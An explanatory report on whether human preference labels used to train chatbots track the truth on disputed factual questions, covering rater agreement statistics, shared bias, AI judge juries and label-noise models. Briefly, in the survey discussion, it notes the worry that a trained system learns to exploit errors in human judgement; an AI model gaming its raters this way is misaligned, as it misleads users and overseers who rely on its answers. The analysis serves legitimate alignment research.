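# How reliably human preference labels track the truth on contested empirical questions

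## What preference labels are and what accuracy would require of them

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person preferred, or the score they gave a single answer. The people who give these labels, called raters, include contract workers, employees of AI developers, and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. Developers use the labels to train chatbots and compare versions. For many purposes, a label only needs to record a rater's taste. On a question of fact, it also matters whether the preferred answer is true, and where people dispute the fact, raters may be as divided or mistaken as everyone else.

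### From one choice to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Prediction alone does not make it answer questions. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model fresh from this first stage gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with stray facts about 2006. Another model, after further training, gives his name and his dates in office and stops. That further training begins with worked examples of questions and good answers, and preference labels are used after that.

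Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is yes: when labour costs more, employers buy less of it. Answer B is no, or not noticeably: employers raise prices a little and lose fewer staff, so the number of jobs hardly moves. The usual way to learn from a choice between them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

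1. Raters compare A with B by some criterion that the developer has set.
2. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large set of such comparisons, so that it can score any answer by how well raters would be likely to receive it.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

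Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labeled pairs, but they still depend on the labels for much the same information.

The third step needs a way to turn choices into numbers. Most developers use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, whose role Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, explains. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers B is

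$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If 70 raters in 100 choose B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in B's favour. The gap is 0.85 if the 70 know the research on wages, and it is 0.85 if they liked B's tone. (A real reward model fits all its pairs at once, so no single gap comes out this neatly, but the reasons are missing from the data all the same.)

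Raters sometimes grade how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that makes the rater favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong. If two answers both misdescribe the research on wages, the label records which misdescription the rater preferred.

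Developers train on preference labels, an indirect signal, mostly because nobody can write down the goal itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how learning systems exploit loopholes in goals that designers specify by hand, and argues that human feedback is often closer to what the designers want. It also reports a worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. A reward model that has learned such an error will consistently reward responses that exploit it.

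### What a rater's choice can express

A rater may pick B for several reasons, whether or not it is true. She may like it better because it is shorter or warmer, and have no view on wages. She may believe it. Or she may endorse it without believing it. For example, a rater who privately thinks that minimum wages reduce employment might still choose B because it seems kinder to low-paid workers, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, or because she guesses that the company paying her wants it.

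A rater's choice of answer B reflects what she likes, believes and will endorse, but whether B is true depends on facts about labour markets. Her choice is a dependable guide to whether B is true only if three conditions hold: she judges the pair on accuracy and not on style, she chooses the answer she believes, and her belief is more likely to be right than wrong. When one of these conditions fails, the label looks the same as any other. It may even be correct, since a rater with a false belief can pick the true answer for its tone.

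*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on an earlier part of this chain, whether the label reflects a real preference. Its conditions are that raters share an understanding of what they are judging, that their views stay stable over time and context, and that the interface captures those views without distortion. These conditions are demanding, and people do answer questions on which they hold no opinion (a "non-attitude" in survey research). But a label could meet all of them and still be factually wrong, because the rater may be mistaken.

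What counts as an accurate label also depends on what developers think they are asking raters for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: they can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, openly gives raters the first role, stating that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating them as sources of evidence. A label can be wrong about the minimum wage only if it is meant to be evidence about the minimum wage. If it is meant to match the designers' judgment, it is wrong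 when it differs from that judgment, regardless of how the minimum wage actually affects employment.

Raters often cannot tell whose standards to apply. OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater reading this would not know whether to follow company policy, her own standards or the community's. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. That is plausible, but he offers it as an untested conjecture.

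### Contested empirical questions

A contested empirical question has a true answer in principle, but people disagree about what it is. "Would raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" is such a question once somebody specifies the size of the rise, the place, the group of workers and the period. The answer is yes if employment ends up lower than it would have been without the rise, though nobody can observe what it would have been. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" does not qualify, because the answer depends on what one values.

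Some of these questions are publicly contested, meaning that the public disputes them although specialists largely agree. The standard example is whether human activity is warming the climate. Others are expert-contested, meaning that specialists themselves are divided. For example, economists who specialize in the minimum wage disagree about how many jobs a given increase eliminates, and some doubt that a moderate increase eliminates any.

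To grade raters for accuracy, a researcher needs a reference answer, which the study treats as correct. For human-caused warming, she can use the specialists' conclusion because several independent lines of evidence support it and the people who know the evidence best have converged on it. A consensus can be wrong, but a rater who rejects this one is very probably mistaken. The researcher can't justify a reference answer on the minimum wage this way, because economists disagree about its effect on jobs. If she adopts one side's answer, she marks many competent economists as wrong. If she uses the majority view of a panel of economists, she measures agreement with the panel and needs a further argument to call that accuracy. She could instead use "economists disagree about this" as the reference answer, which can be checked, but getting it right wouldn't show whether a rater knows how the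 minimum wage affects jobs.

A single subject can include both public and expert disputes. Some people dispute that human activity warms the climate, while climate scientists still argue over exactly how much warming follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### Facts and values in the same rating

Raters seldom see an empirical claim by itself. For example, an answer might conclude that a higher minimum wage helps the poor and does little harm. Whether jobs disappear is an empirical question, but whether the harm is "little" depends on how one weighs a lost job against someone else's pay rise. A rater who opposes the policy may accept everything the answer says about employment and still reject it for calling the harm little. Raters with different politics would probably also disagree about which of two accurate answers was complete if one gave only the effect on jobs and the other added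 the effect on wages. Even a rater who tries to look only at the facts has to decide how much evidence justifies a flat "yes", and that depends partly on how bad she thinks it would be to get it wrong.

All of this goes into one label, and Lambert makes the same complaint about the reward model, which compresses honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single number. Coyne proposes using separate raters and differently worded questions for each quality. For facts, he suggests a question like "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" This should reduce the influence of style and politics, but it would not correct for a rater who sincerely believes something false.

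Coyne's scheme also fits contested facts poorly. He puts a question about the correct dose of a medicine under evidence, which means raters should have relevant knowledge. But he puts the question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election under authority, which means raters should represent the public, although he grants that the election has an objective answer. His reason is that answering or refusing is itself a political act. That is a fair reason to consult the public about refusals, but a representative sample only shows what the public thinks, which cannot be assumed to be correct on a publicly contested question.

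### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree, and validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, in this case whether an answer is true. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, because she will make the same choice if she sees the same pair a month later, but her labels measure length. Ghafouri and colleagues give a less artificial case, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent, and all three would then pass a consistency check.

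Taking the majority of more labels reduces random error, which differs from rater to rater, but it can increase the error from shared bias, which pushes many raters in the same direction. Suppose each rater knows the right answer but slips one time in five, independently of the others. A single label is then wrong 20% of the time, and the majority of eleven raters is wrong only about 1% of the time. Now suppose instead that seven in ten people sincerely believe a false claim, and that the developer draws raters from this population at random. A single label is wrong 70% of the time and the majority of eleven is wrong about 92% of the time, so the extra labels make the result less accurate and also make the wrong answer look better supported.

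Shared bias is to be expected on publicly contested questions, since large groups of people hold the same mistaken view for the same reasons. The labels alone cannot show whether a 70 per cent preference for B comes from careful raters who sometimes make mistakes or from a pool in which most people are misinformed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's statement of the problem

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats this difficulty as a research problem, which it calls "systematic human error". Its *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for The Alignment Project fund, lists reasons why human judgments might put systematic error into training: idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In the setting it describes, human raters, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, express preferences about a model's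 text, code or actions, and developers use these preferences to train the model. The model has more knowledge of the task than the raters do, and the quality of its outputs is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time. The problem is how to train a model whose outputs are in fact good despite the raters' limitations.

We can speak of error in preference labels only if we assume that quality is knowable; otherwise there is only disagreement. The assumption suits contested empirical questions, which by definition have true answers. It helps much less in practice when experts disagree, because no one gains a reference answer just because the question is answerable in theory. Quality is also broader than truth. The institute's example is that an output's consequences may be unambiguously good or bad, which would rarely be the case for an answer about the minimum wage.

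The word "systematic" is also ambiguous, because an error can be systematic within one rater or across most raters. A rater with an idiosyncratic belief will make the same mistake every time, but if such beliefs really are idiosyncratic, they differ between raters and much of the damage averages out. A cognitive bias that most people have does not average out. The institute's list contains both kinds of error. Some of the remedies it wants researchers to try, such as pooling the judgments of several raters and weighting them by confidence, look far more promising for idiosyncratic beliefs than for shared biases.

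It is still unclear how much bias of either sort actual labels contain. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal from UK AISI and several universities, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures and cite decades of experiments on how people compare options. For example, an irrelevant third option can shift a preference between two others, and people often stop searching once they find something adequate. They assert that the same distortions affect the feedback behind commercial AI systems, but concede that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. For now, the claim rests mainly on analogy.

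### Human labels in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of training signal. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model automatically when its answer matches a known solution or its code passes a test. For much of the rest, they have another AI model rate the outputs. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* calls AI feedback the default and estimates that it costs less than a cent per item, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human label.

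Developers still use human raters, though. Anthropic describes engaging workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Lambert reports that leading developers still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks still need human judgments as a reference point. The exact mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models is not public.

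Automatic checks help little with contested empirical questions. According to Lambert, developers use preferences where there is no right answer to check against, as with poems or tone. The minimum wage question has a right answer, but no program can look it up, so a human or an AI has to rate the answers to it too. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb for choosing between the two, which is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. This may well hold for tone, but human labels are biased on a question where most of the raters share a false belief.

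## What agreement between raters can show about accuracy

A developer without reference answers can still measure how often two raters choose the same answer. How strongly high agreement indicates accurate labels depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, their accuracy can be estimated closely from how often they agree. If they share mistakes, agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy but no useful lower limit, and adding raters does not help.

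### Agreement when errors are independent

Take the simplest case: a pair of answers, exactly one of them true, and raters who try to pick the true one. Let *a* be the probability that a rater succeeds, the same for every rater and every pair. Two raters agree if both are right, which happens with probability *a*², or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1−*a*)². (With only two options, two raters who are both wrong must have picked the same false answer.) Their rate of agreement *A* is therefore

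$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

and solving for accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, 2*A*−1 is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and each rater's accuracy *a* is either 84% or 16%. Raters who pick the false answer 84% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as raters who pick the true answer that often. People usually discard the lower solution because they expect raters to do better than chance. That assumption is safe when the task is to spot the most common colour in a picture, but it may be false on a publicly contested question, and the agreement rate can't be used to check it.

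The formula also shows that raters can be fairly accurate even when their agreement is modest. Raters who are right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of pairs, and raters who are right 80% of the time agree on 68%. So if the errors are independent, a developer who sees 58% agreement shouldn't conclude that the labels are close to random.

### Agreement when errors are shared

Here, raters are independent if, once you know the true answer, learning that one rater got it wrong doesn't help you predict whether another did. Raters who have never met can still fail this condition if they grew up with the same false belief.

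Suppose 70% of the pairs in a dataset concern ordinary matters, on which each rater is right 90% of the time. The other 30% concern questions on which most people are misinformed, and each rater is right on only 20% of those.

| | Ordinary pairs (70%) | Misinformed pairs (30%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single rater is right | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Two raters agree | 82% | 68% | 77.8% |
| A very large majority is right | about 100% | about 0% | about 70% |
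| A perfectly accurate model matches a rater | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| A model that copies the majority matches a rater | 90% | 80% | 87% |

The formula gives an accuracy of 87% for 77.8% agreement, but the raters' true accuracy is 69%. The overestimate comes from the misinformed pairs, where two raters agree 68% of the time, mostly because both are wrong. Taking a majority vote barely improves accuracy. The majority is right on about 71% of pairs with three raters and about 70% with either eleven or a thousand.

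A better analysis of the votes wouldn't solve this problem. A second dataset could differ from the first only in that raters are right 80% of the time, instead of 20%, on the difficult 30% of pairs. Their overall accuracy would then be 87%. But if the true answer is equally likely to appear first or second, every pattern of votes would be as common as in the first dataset, and raters would agree equally often. A developer who has only the votes couldn't tell which of the two datasets she has.

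Agreement still sets an upper limit on average accuracy. For a given average accuracy, variation in accuracy from one question to the next can only raise agreement, because the curve *a*² + (1−*a*)² bends upwards. So if raters judge separately and agree on 77.8% of pairs, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 87%, but no higher, whether or not they share beliefs.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a similar limit for any number of options. Two raters agree whenever both are right. If one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, both are right with probability at least *a*², where *a* is their average accuracy. Agreement is therefore at least *a*², so average accuracy is at most the square root of agreement. Raters who agree 73% of the time can be at most 85% accurate on average. The assumption about raters being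 right together usually holds when they share errors, so the limit usually applies then too.

The limit was tested on tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 generated images. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes, and the limit stayed above the true accuracy in both tasks. Such tasks test the proof and the assumption, but they give little indication of how far below the limit raters fall on a disputed question.

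### The agreement ceiling

Developers often score a model by how often it matches human labels. The agreement ceiling is the score a perfectly accurate model would get. Against a single rater's labels, it equals that rater's accuracy. For the independent raters above, who agree with each other 73% of the time, the ceiling is 84%, so an accurate enough model can match a rater more often than a second rater does.

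Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran a large set of simulations and found that models could exceed the level of agreement between raters, especially when the raters were noisy and applied different standards. Many researchers have treated that level as the most a model can reach.

When raters share an error, a model that repeats it can outscore an accurate one. In the example with misinformed raters, the accurate model scores 69%, below the 77.8% rate at which raters agree with each other. A model that copies the majority scores 87%, so a developer who picks the higher scorer would choose the model that repeats the popular mistake, based on an 18-point gap. The gap grows to 30 points when majority labels are the reference, as in many benchmarks, because the accurate model then scores 70% and the copying model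 scores 100%.

Xu and colleagues also offer a way to certify that a model is more accurate than the average human. They treat the model's agreement with the combined human label as a lower limit on its accuracy. This is valid if, where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than the same wrong one. They conclude from this that several language models had overtaken the average rater. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one model matched the combined label 91.9% of the time, while the average rater's accuracy was, by their estimate, no more than 90.4%. The assumption is reasonable for a model whose mistakes are its own, but it fails for one that has learned the raters' mistakes, such as the copier, which matches the majority every time and is right 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small set of true answers, where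 possible, to check the assumption.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes simulating the truth and the raters' errors to find the highest score that a dataset can support. A model that outscores a realistic simulated human deserves suspicion because it may have learned noise in the labels. The paper applies this method to a common dataset for detecting controversial topics and concludes that researchers would need more labels to tell better methods from worse ones.

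### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is partly luck. Two people who toss coins agree half the time, and two people who nearly always say "true" agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. If *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

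Suppose raters compare two answers shown in random order, so each rater chooses the first answer about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. Now suppose raters mark single answers as true or false, and each marks 80% of them true. By chance, two raters would both say "true" on 64% of answers and both say "false" on 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. The same 73% raw agreement then gives a kappa of 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16.

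Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. A shared false belief raises kappa because it makes raters agree far more often than they would by chance. The partly misinformed raters are right 69% of the time and have a kappa of 0.56, while the independent raters are right 84% of the time and have a kappa of 0.46. A developer who used kappa to choose between these groups would choose the less accurate one.

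### Why validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability

Psychologists measure reliability as the correlation between two ratings of the same thing, and validity as the correlation between a rating and what it is meant to measure. Validity can be no higher than the square root of reliability, so if two ratings correlate at 0.25, neither can correlate with the truth at more than 0.5.

Each rating is the sum of a stable part (the average that all such raters would give the item) and a random error. The error is unrelated to the truth, so a rating can't correlate more strongly with the truth than with its own stable part. Its correlation with the stable part is the square root of the reliability.

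For pairs shown in random order, reliability is 2*A* − 1, the same as kappa, and validity is 2*a* − 1. The independent raters have a reliability of 0.46, which limits their validity to its square root, 0.68. Their actual validity is 2 × 0.84 − 1, or 0.68, which equals the limit because the correct answer is the only consistent influence on their votes. The partly misinformed raters have a reliability of 0.56, which allows a validity of up to 0.75, but their actual validity is 0.38.

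Averaging more raters raises both reliability and the upper limit on validity towards 1, but validity itself doesn't rise to match. If a developer drew two very large panels from the misinformed pool, their majorities would agree on almost every pair, yet each majority would still correlate with the truth at only about 0.40.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for asking more people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with one right answer. If each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and *p* is above one half, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 100%. If *p* is 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

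When *p* is below one half, the theorem's result reverses, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong, as with the eleven raters drawn from a mostly misinformed population. A single voter would then be the better choice.

The theorem should be applied using the probability that a rater is right on the particular question, which an average over many questions can hide. The partly misinformed raters are right 69% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on some questions and 20% on the rest. A large majority of them is therefore almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, even though putting 69% into the theorem would suggest that it is nearly infallible on both.

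### The effective number of raters

Statisticians often summarise shared error with the correlation between two raters' errors, ρ (rho). It is 0 if knowing that one rater is wrong says nothing about another, and 1 if they are always wrong together. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ². The variance of the average of *n* raters' errors is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

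With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. So *n* correlated raters give an average that is only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A hundred raters whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to about 5 independent raters (100/20.8). Another hundred would add almost nothing, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. In the misinformed pool, ρ is about 0.48, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about two independent raters.

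The effective number of raters measures how much less evidence a panel provides than its head count suggests. The accuracy of the panel's majority depends on whether raters are more likely to be right than wrong on each question, so it can differ from the accuracy of that many independent raters. Suppose raters are always right on half the questions and right 55% of the time on the rest. Their errors correlate at 0.29, so no panel counts as more than 3.4 raters. But the majority of a thousand raters would be right almost every time, because each rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. In the misinformed pool, the majority of a thousand is wrong on three questions in ten, because raters are more likely to be wrong than right on those questions.

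### Juries of AI judges

The best recent measurements of correlated error come from AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of human raters. Developers sometimes combine several into a jury, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers as judges. On 1,000 items, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Kohli then simulated a panel of judges with the same error rates who voted independently, allowing for some items being harder for everyone. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine real judges were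 wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if they had voted independently. When the real judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Prompting did little to fix this. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. The judges whose errors matched most closely came from different companies, so using judges from more companies was not a reliable fix either.

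Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between four and six independent ones, which makes humans look about twice as independent as the AI judges. But the reference answer for each item was the majority choice of 100 human raters, so the test counted any mistake that most humans shared as correct and marked any judge that avoided it as wrong. The estimate shows that humans vary more widely around their own majority than the AI judges do, but it can't show that humans have less shared bias, because the method hides all the bias they share. Kohli repeated the test on answer pairs whose reference answers did not come from a vote, and there the nine AI judges were equivalent to two independent ones.

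Better models do not seem to solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from five small models counted as only 3.5 independent judges. They then tested three leading 2026 models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were much more accurate, judging 91 to 93% of 400 pairs correctly, but they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Their remaining errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers, because the pairs come from the second version of the RewardBench benchmark, which Kohli avoided because other AI models had supplied some of its reference answers.

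The same experiment shows why a jury's effective number is a poor guide to its accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues themselves warn. A mixed jury of eleven strong and weak judges had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three strong judges had an effective number of 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

Correlation can also make a comparison between two systems look more conclusive than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 answer pairs from one category and tested whether one set of answers was better than the other. In 28% of these draws, the difference was statistically significant when they counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted each pair once. A study that collects ten human labels per pair makes the same mistake if it counts each label as a separate observation.

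Polling one judge repeatedly is worse still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took several samples from the same model and found that a small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Assuming independent votes gave poor predictions of jury accuracy. Predictions that used the measured correlation and assumed that accuracy varies across items along a particular smooth curve were always within two percentage points. The assumed curve matters as much as the correlation. For the raters who are always right on half the questions and right 55% of the time on the rest, the same method would predict that the majority vote of a very large group is right about 86% of the time, when it would be right almost every time.

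Agreement between raters cannot replace a check against outside evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) focuses on cases where every member of a jury accepts the same corrupted factual claim. It proposes checking an accepted claim against sources when there is a high risk that all the jurors missed an error.

### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

The agreement rate between two raters gives one equation, which is enough to calculate their accuracy only if both are equally accurate. With three or more raters, researchers can estimate each one's accuracy separately without knowing any of the true answers. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 for inferring patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain mistakes.

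A small example shows how it can work. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. Turn each agreement rate *A* into 2*A*−1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If errors are independent and the true answer is equally likely to come first or second, each of these numbers is the product of two raters' values of 2*a*−1. For rater 1,

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

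so 2*a*₁−1 is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same step gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. (The mirror image, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, fits the votes equally well.)

The full model allows more than two options and different kinds of mistake. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, sets it out formally. Each rater *m* has a table of probabilities, *A*ₘ, for giving each label when the truth is *k*, and *d*ₖ is the share of items whose true label is *k*. The probability of seeing a particular set of labels on one item is

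$$P(k_1,\dots,k_M) = \sum_k d_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} A_m(k_m, k)$$

In practice, a computer finds the tables and the true labels by going back and forth between them. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for how bored or engaged the viewer looks, used this procedure:

1. Estimate the correct label for each clip from everyone's labels.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
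3. Estimate the correct labels again, allowing for those error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or the process has run a set number of times.

This works well for a careless rater among careful ones. She often disagrees with the others, so her estimated accuracy falls and her votes lose influence. But the multiplication in the formula is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and describes it as a simplification of reality.

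When raters share a false belief, the assumption fails and the procedure treats the belief as true. If the pool has many of the partly misinformed raters, the first step picks the majority answer for almost every pair, including the 30% on which the majority is wrong. The second step estimates each rater's accuracy at 87%, because that is how often she matches these answers. The third step changes nothing. A specialist who is right on every pair would match the chosen answers only 70% of the time, so the procedure would rate her as the least accurate rater in the pool and give her vote less than half the weight of anyone else's.

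Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method on the AI juries. It scored 70.7% on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote, and 89.5% on another, compared with 88.7%. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracy improved the main result by only 0.2 points. These findings don't apply to rules that use information beyond the votes themselves, such as predictions of how others will vote.

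Medical researchers face the same problem when they use this kind of model to assess diagnostic tests and no perfect test exists. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, notes that if tests tend to err together, the model overestimates their accuracy. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, confirmed that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but found that doing so was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. That is a reason to prefer Dawid–Skene to trusting a single rater.

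An analyst could add the shared errors to the model. But Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that this left more unknowns than their data could determine, so there was no unique estimate. More tests or stronger assumptions may make an estimate possible, although Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe the usual models of this kind as difficult to implement. Even if an analyst correctly finds that raters vote as a bloc on climate questions, she still needs evidence about the climate to find out whether the bloc is right.

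### Random flips and shared bias in a reward model

Most preference datasets contain few votes on the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that raters typically compare each answer only once, so the reward model has to learn from similar pairs. The model still averages over raters, and random error and shared bias affect it differently.

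Only the gap between the two scores matters in the Bradley–Terry formula. Call the true answer T, the false one F, and the gap in T's favour Δ. Then

$$P(T \succ F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on zero. A given rater may therefore lean towards F, but these leanings average out to zero across raters.

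Now let some labels flip at random, because a rater clicks the wrong button or misreads an answer. If the flip rate is ε, the data show T as the winner when T won and the label did not flip, or when F won and the label did:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their analysis on this formula. Suppose 70% of raters would choose T and one label in five flips. T's share falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but T stays ahead. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this always happens:

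$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as ε is below one half, the right-hand side keeps its sign and the better answer still ranks higher. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same relation for direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that do not use a separate reward model.

A developer can make up for randomly flipped labels by collecting more labels, but this is expensive. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, if training corrects for a known flip rate ε, the upper limit on the error in what the model learns is proportional to 1/(1−2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same guarantee as with clean data would therefore take about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

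Shared bias amounts to moving the centre of the raters' leanings away from zero. If raters on average add *m* points to the false answer, then

$$P(T \succ F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta - m)}}$$

and the reward model learns a gap of Δ−*m*. Take the same pair, with a true gap of 0.85, and a shared leaning towards F worth 1.7 points. Only 30% of raters now choose T, and the learned gap is 0.85 in F's favour. With ten labels on the pair, F comes out ahead about 85% of the time, and with a hundred it does so practically always.

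The leaning may come from something other than a belief about the world. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material might change what raters reward. Using the Bradley–Terry model, they show that averaging across raters would not remove such a shift if it lasted and went mostly in one direction, even if each rater's condition were independent of the others'. They have no data from raters, so this source of bias remains hypothetical.

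Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that the size of the gaps between their scores matters less. This makes random noise easier to tolerate, since randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps without changing the order. But their proof assumes that raters are right at least half the time on every pair, however close the two answers are. The partly misinformed raters fail this condition on 30% of pairs, where their error rate is 80%, even though their average error rate of 31% is below half.

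Correcting for noise doesn't fix this either. Chowdhury and colleagues adjust the training formula for the flip rate, which they assume is the same for every pair. In practice, they choose the rate by cross-validation, testing different values on labels held back from training. Those labels come from the same raters, so if most raters believe F, the best-performing value will be one that leads the model to predict F.

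## Agreement and consistency in preference datasets

Developers can check the reliability of preference labels by giving the same pair of answers to several raters and counting how often they choose the same one, or by giving one rater the same pair twice and seeing whether she repeats her choice. Most published checks compare raters with one another, because few preference datasets show a rater the same item twice.

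### Agreement between raters

In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, an early use of RLHF, raters chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For InstructGPT in 2022, agreement was about 73% among the raters who had produced the training data and 77% among a second group who had not. In the same year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled its helpful-and-harmless dataset. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was based on ratings used to evaluate the finished model, not the labels used to train it.

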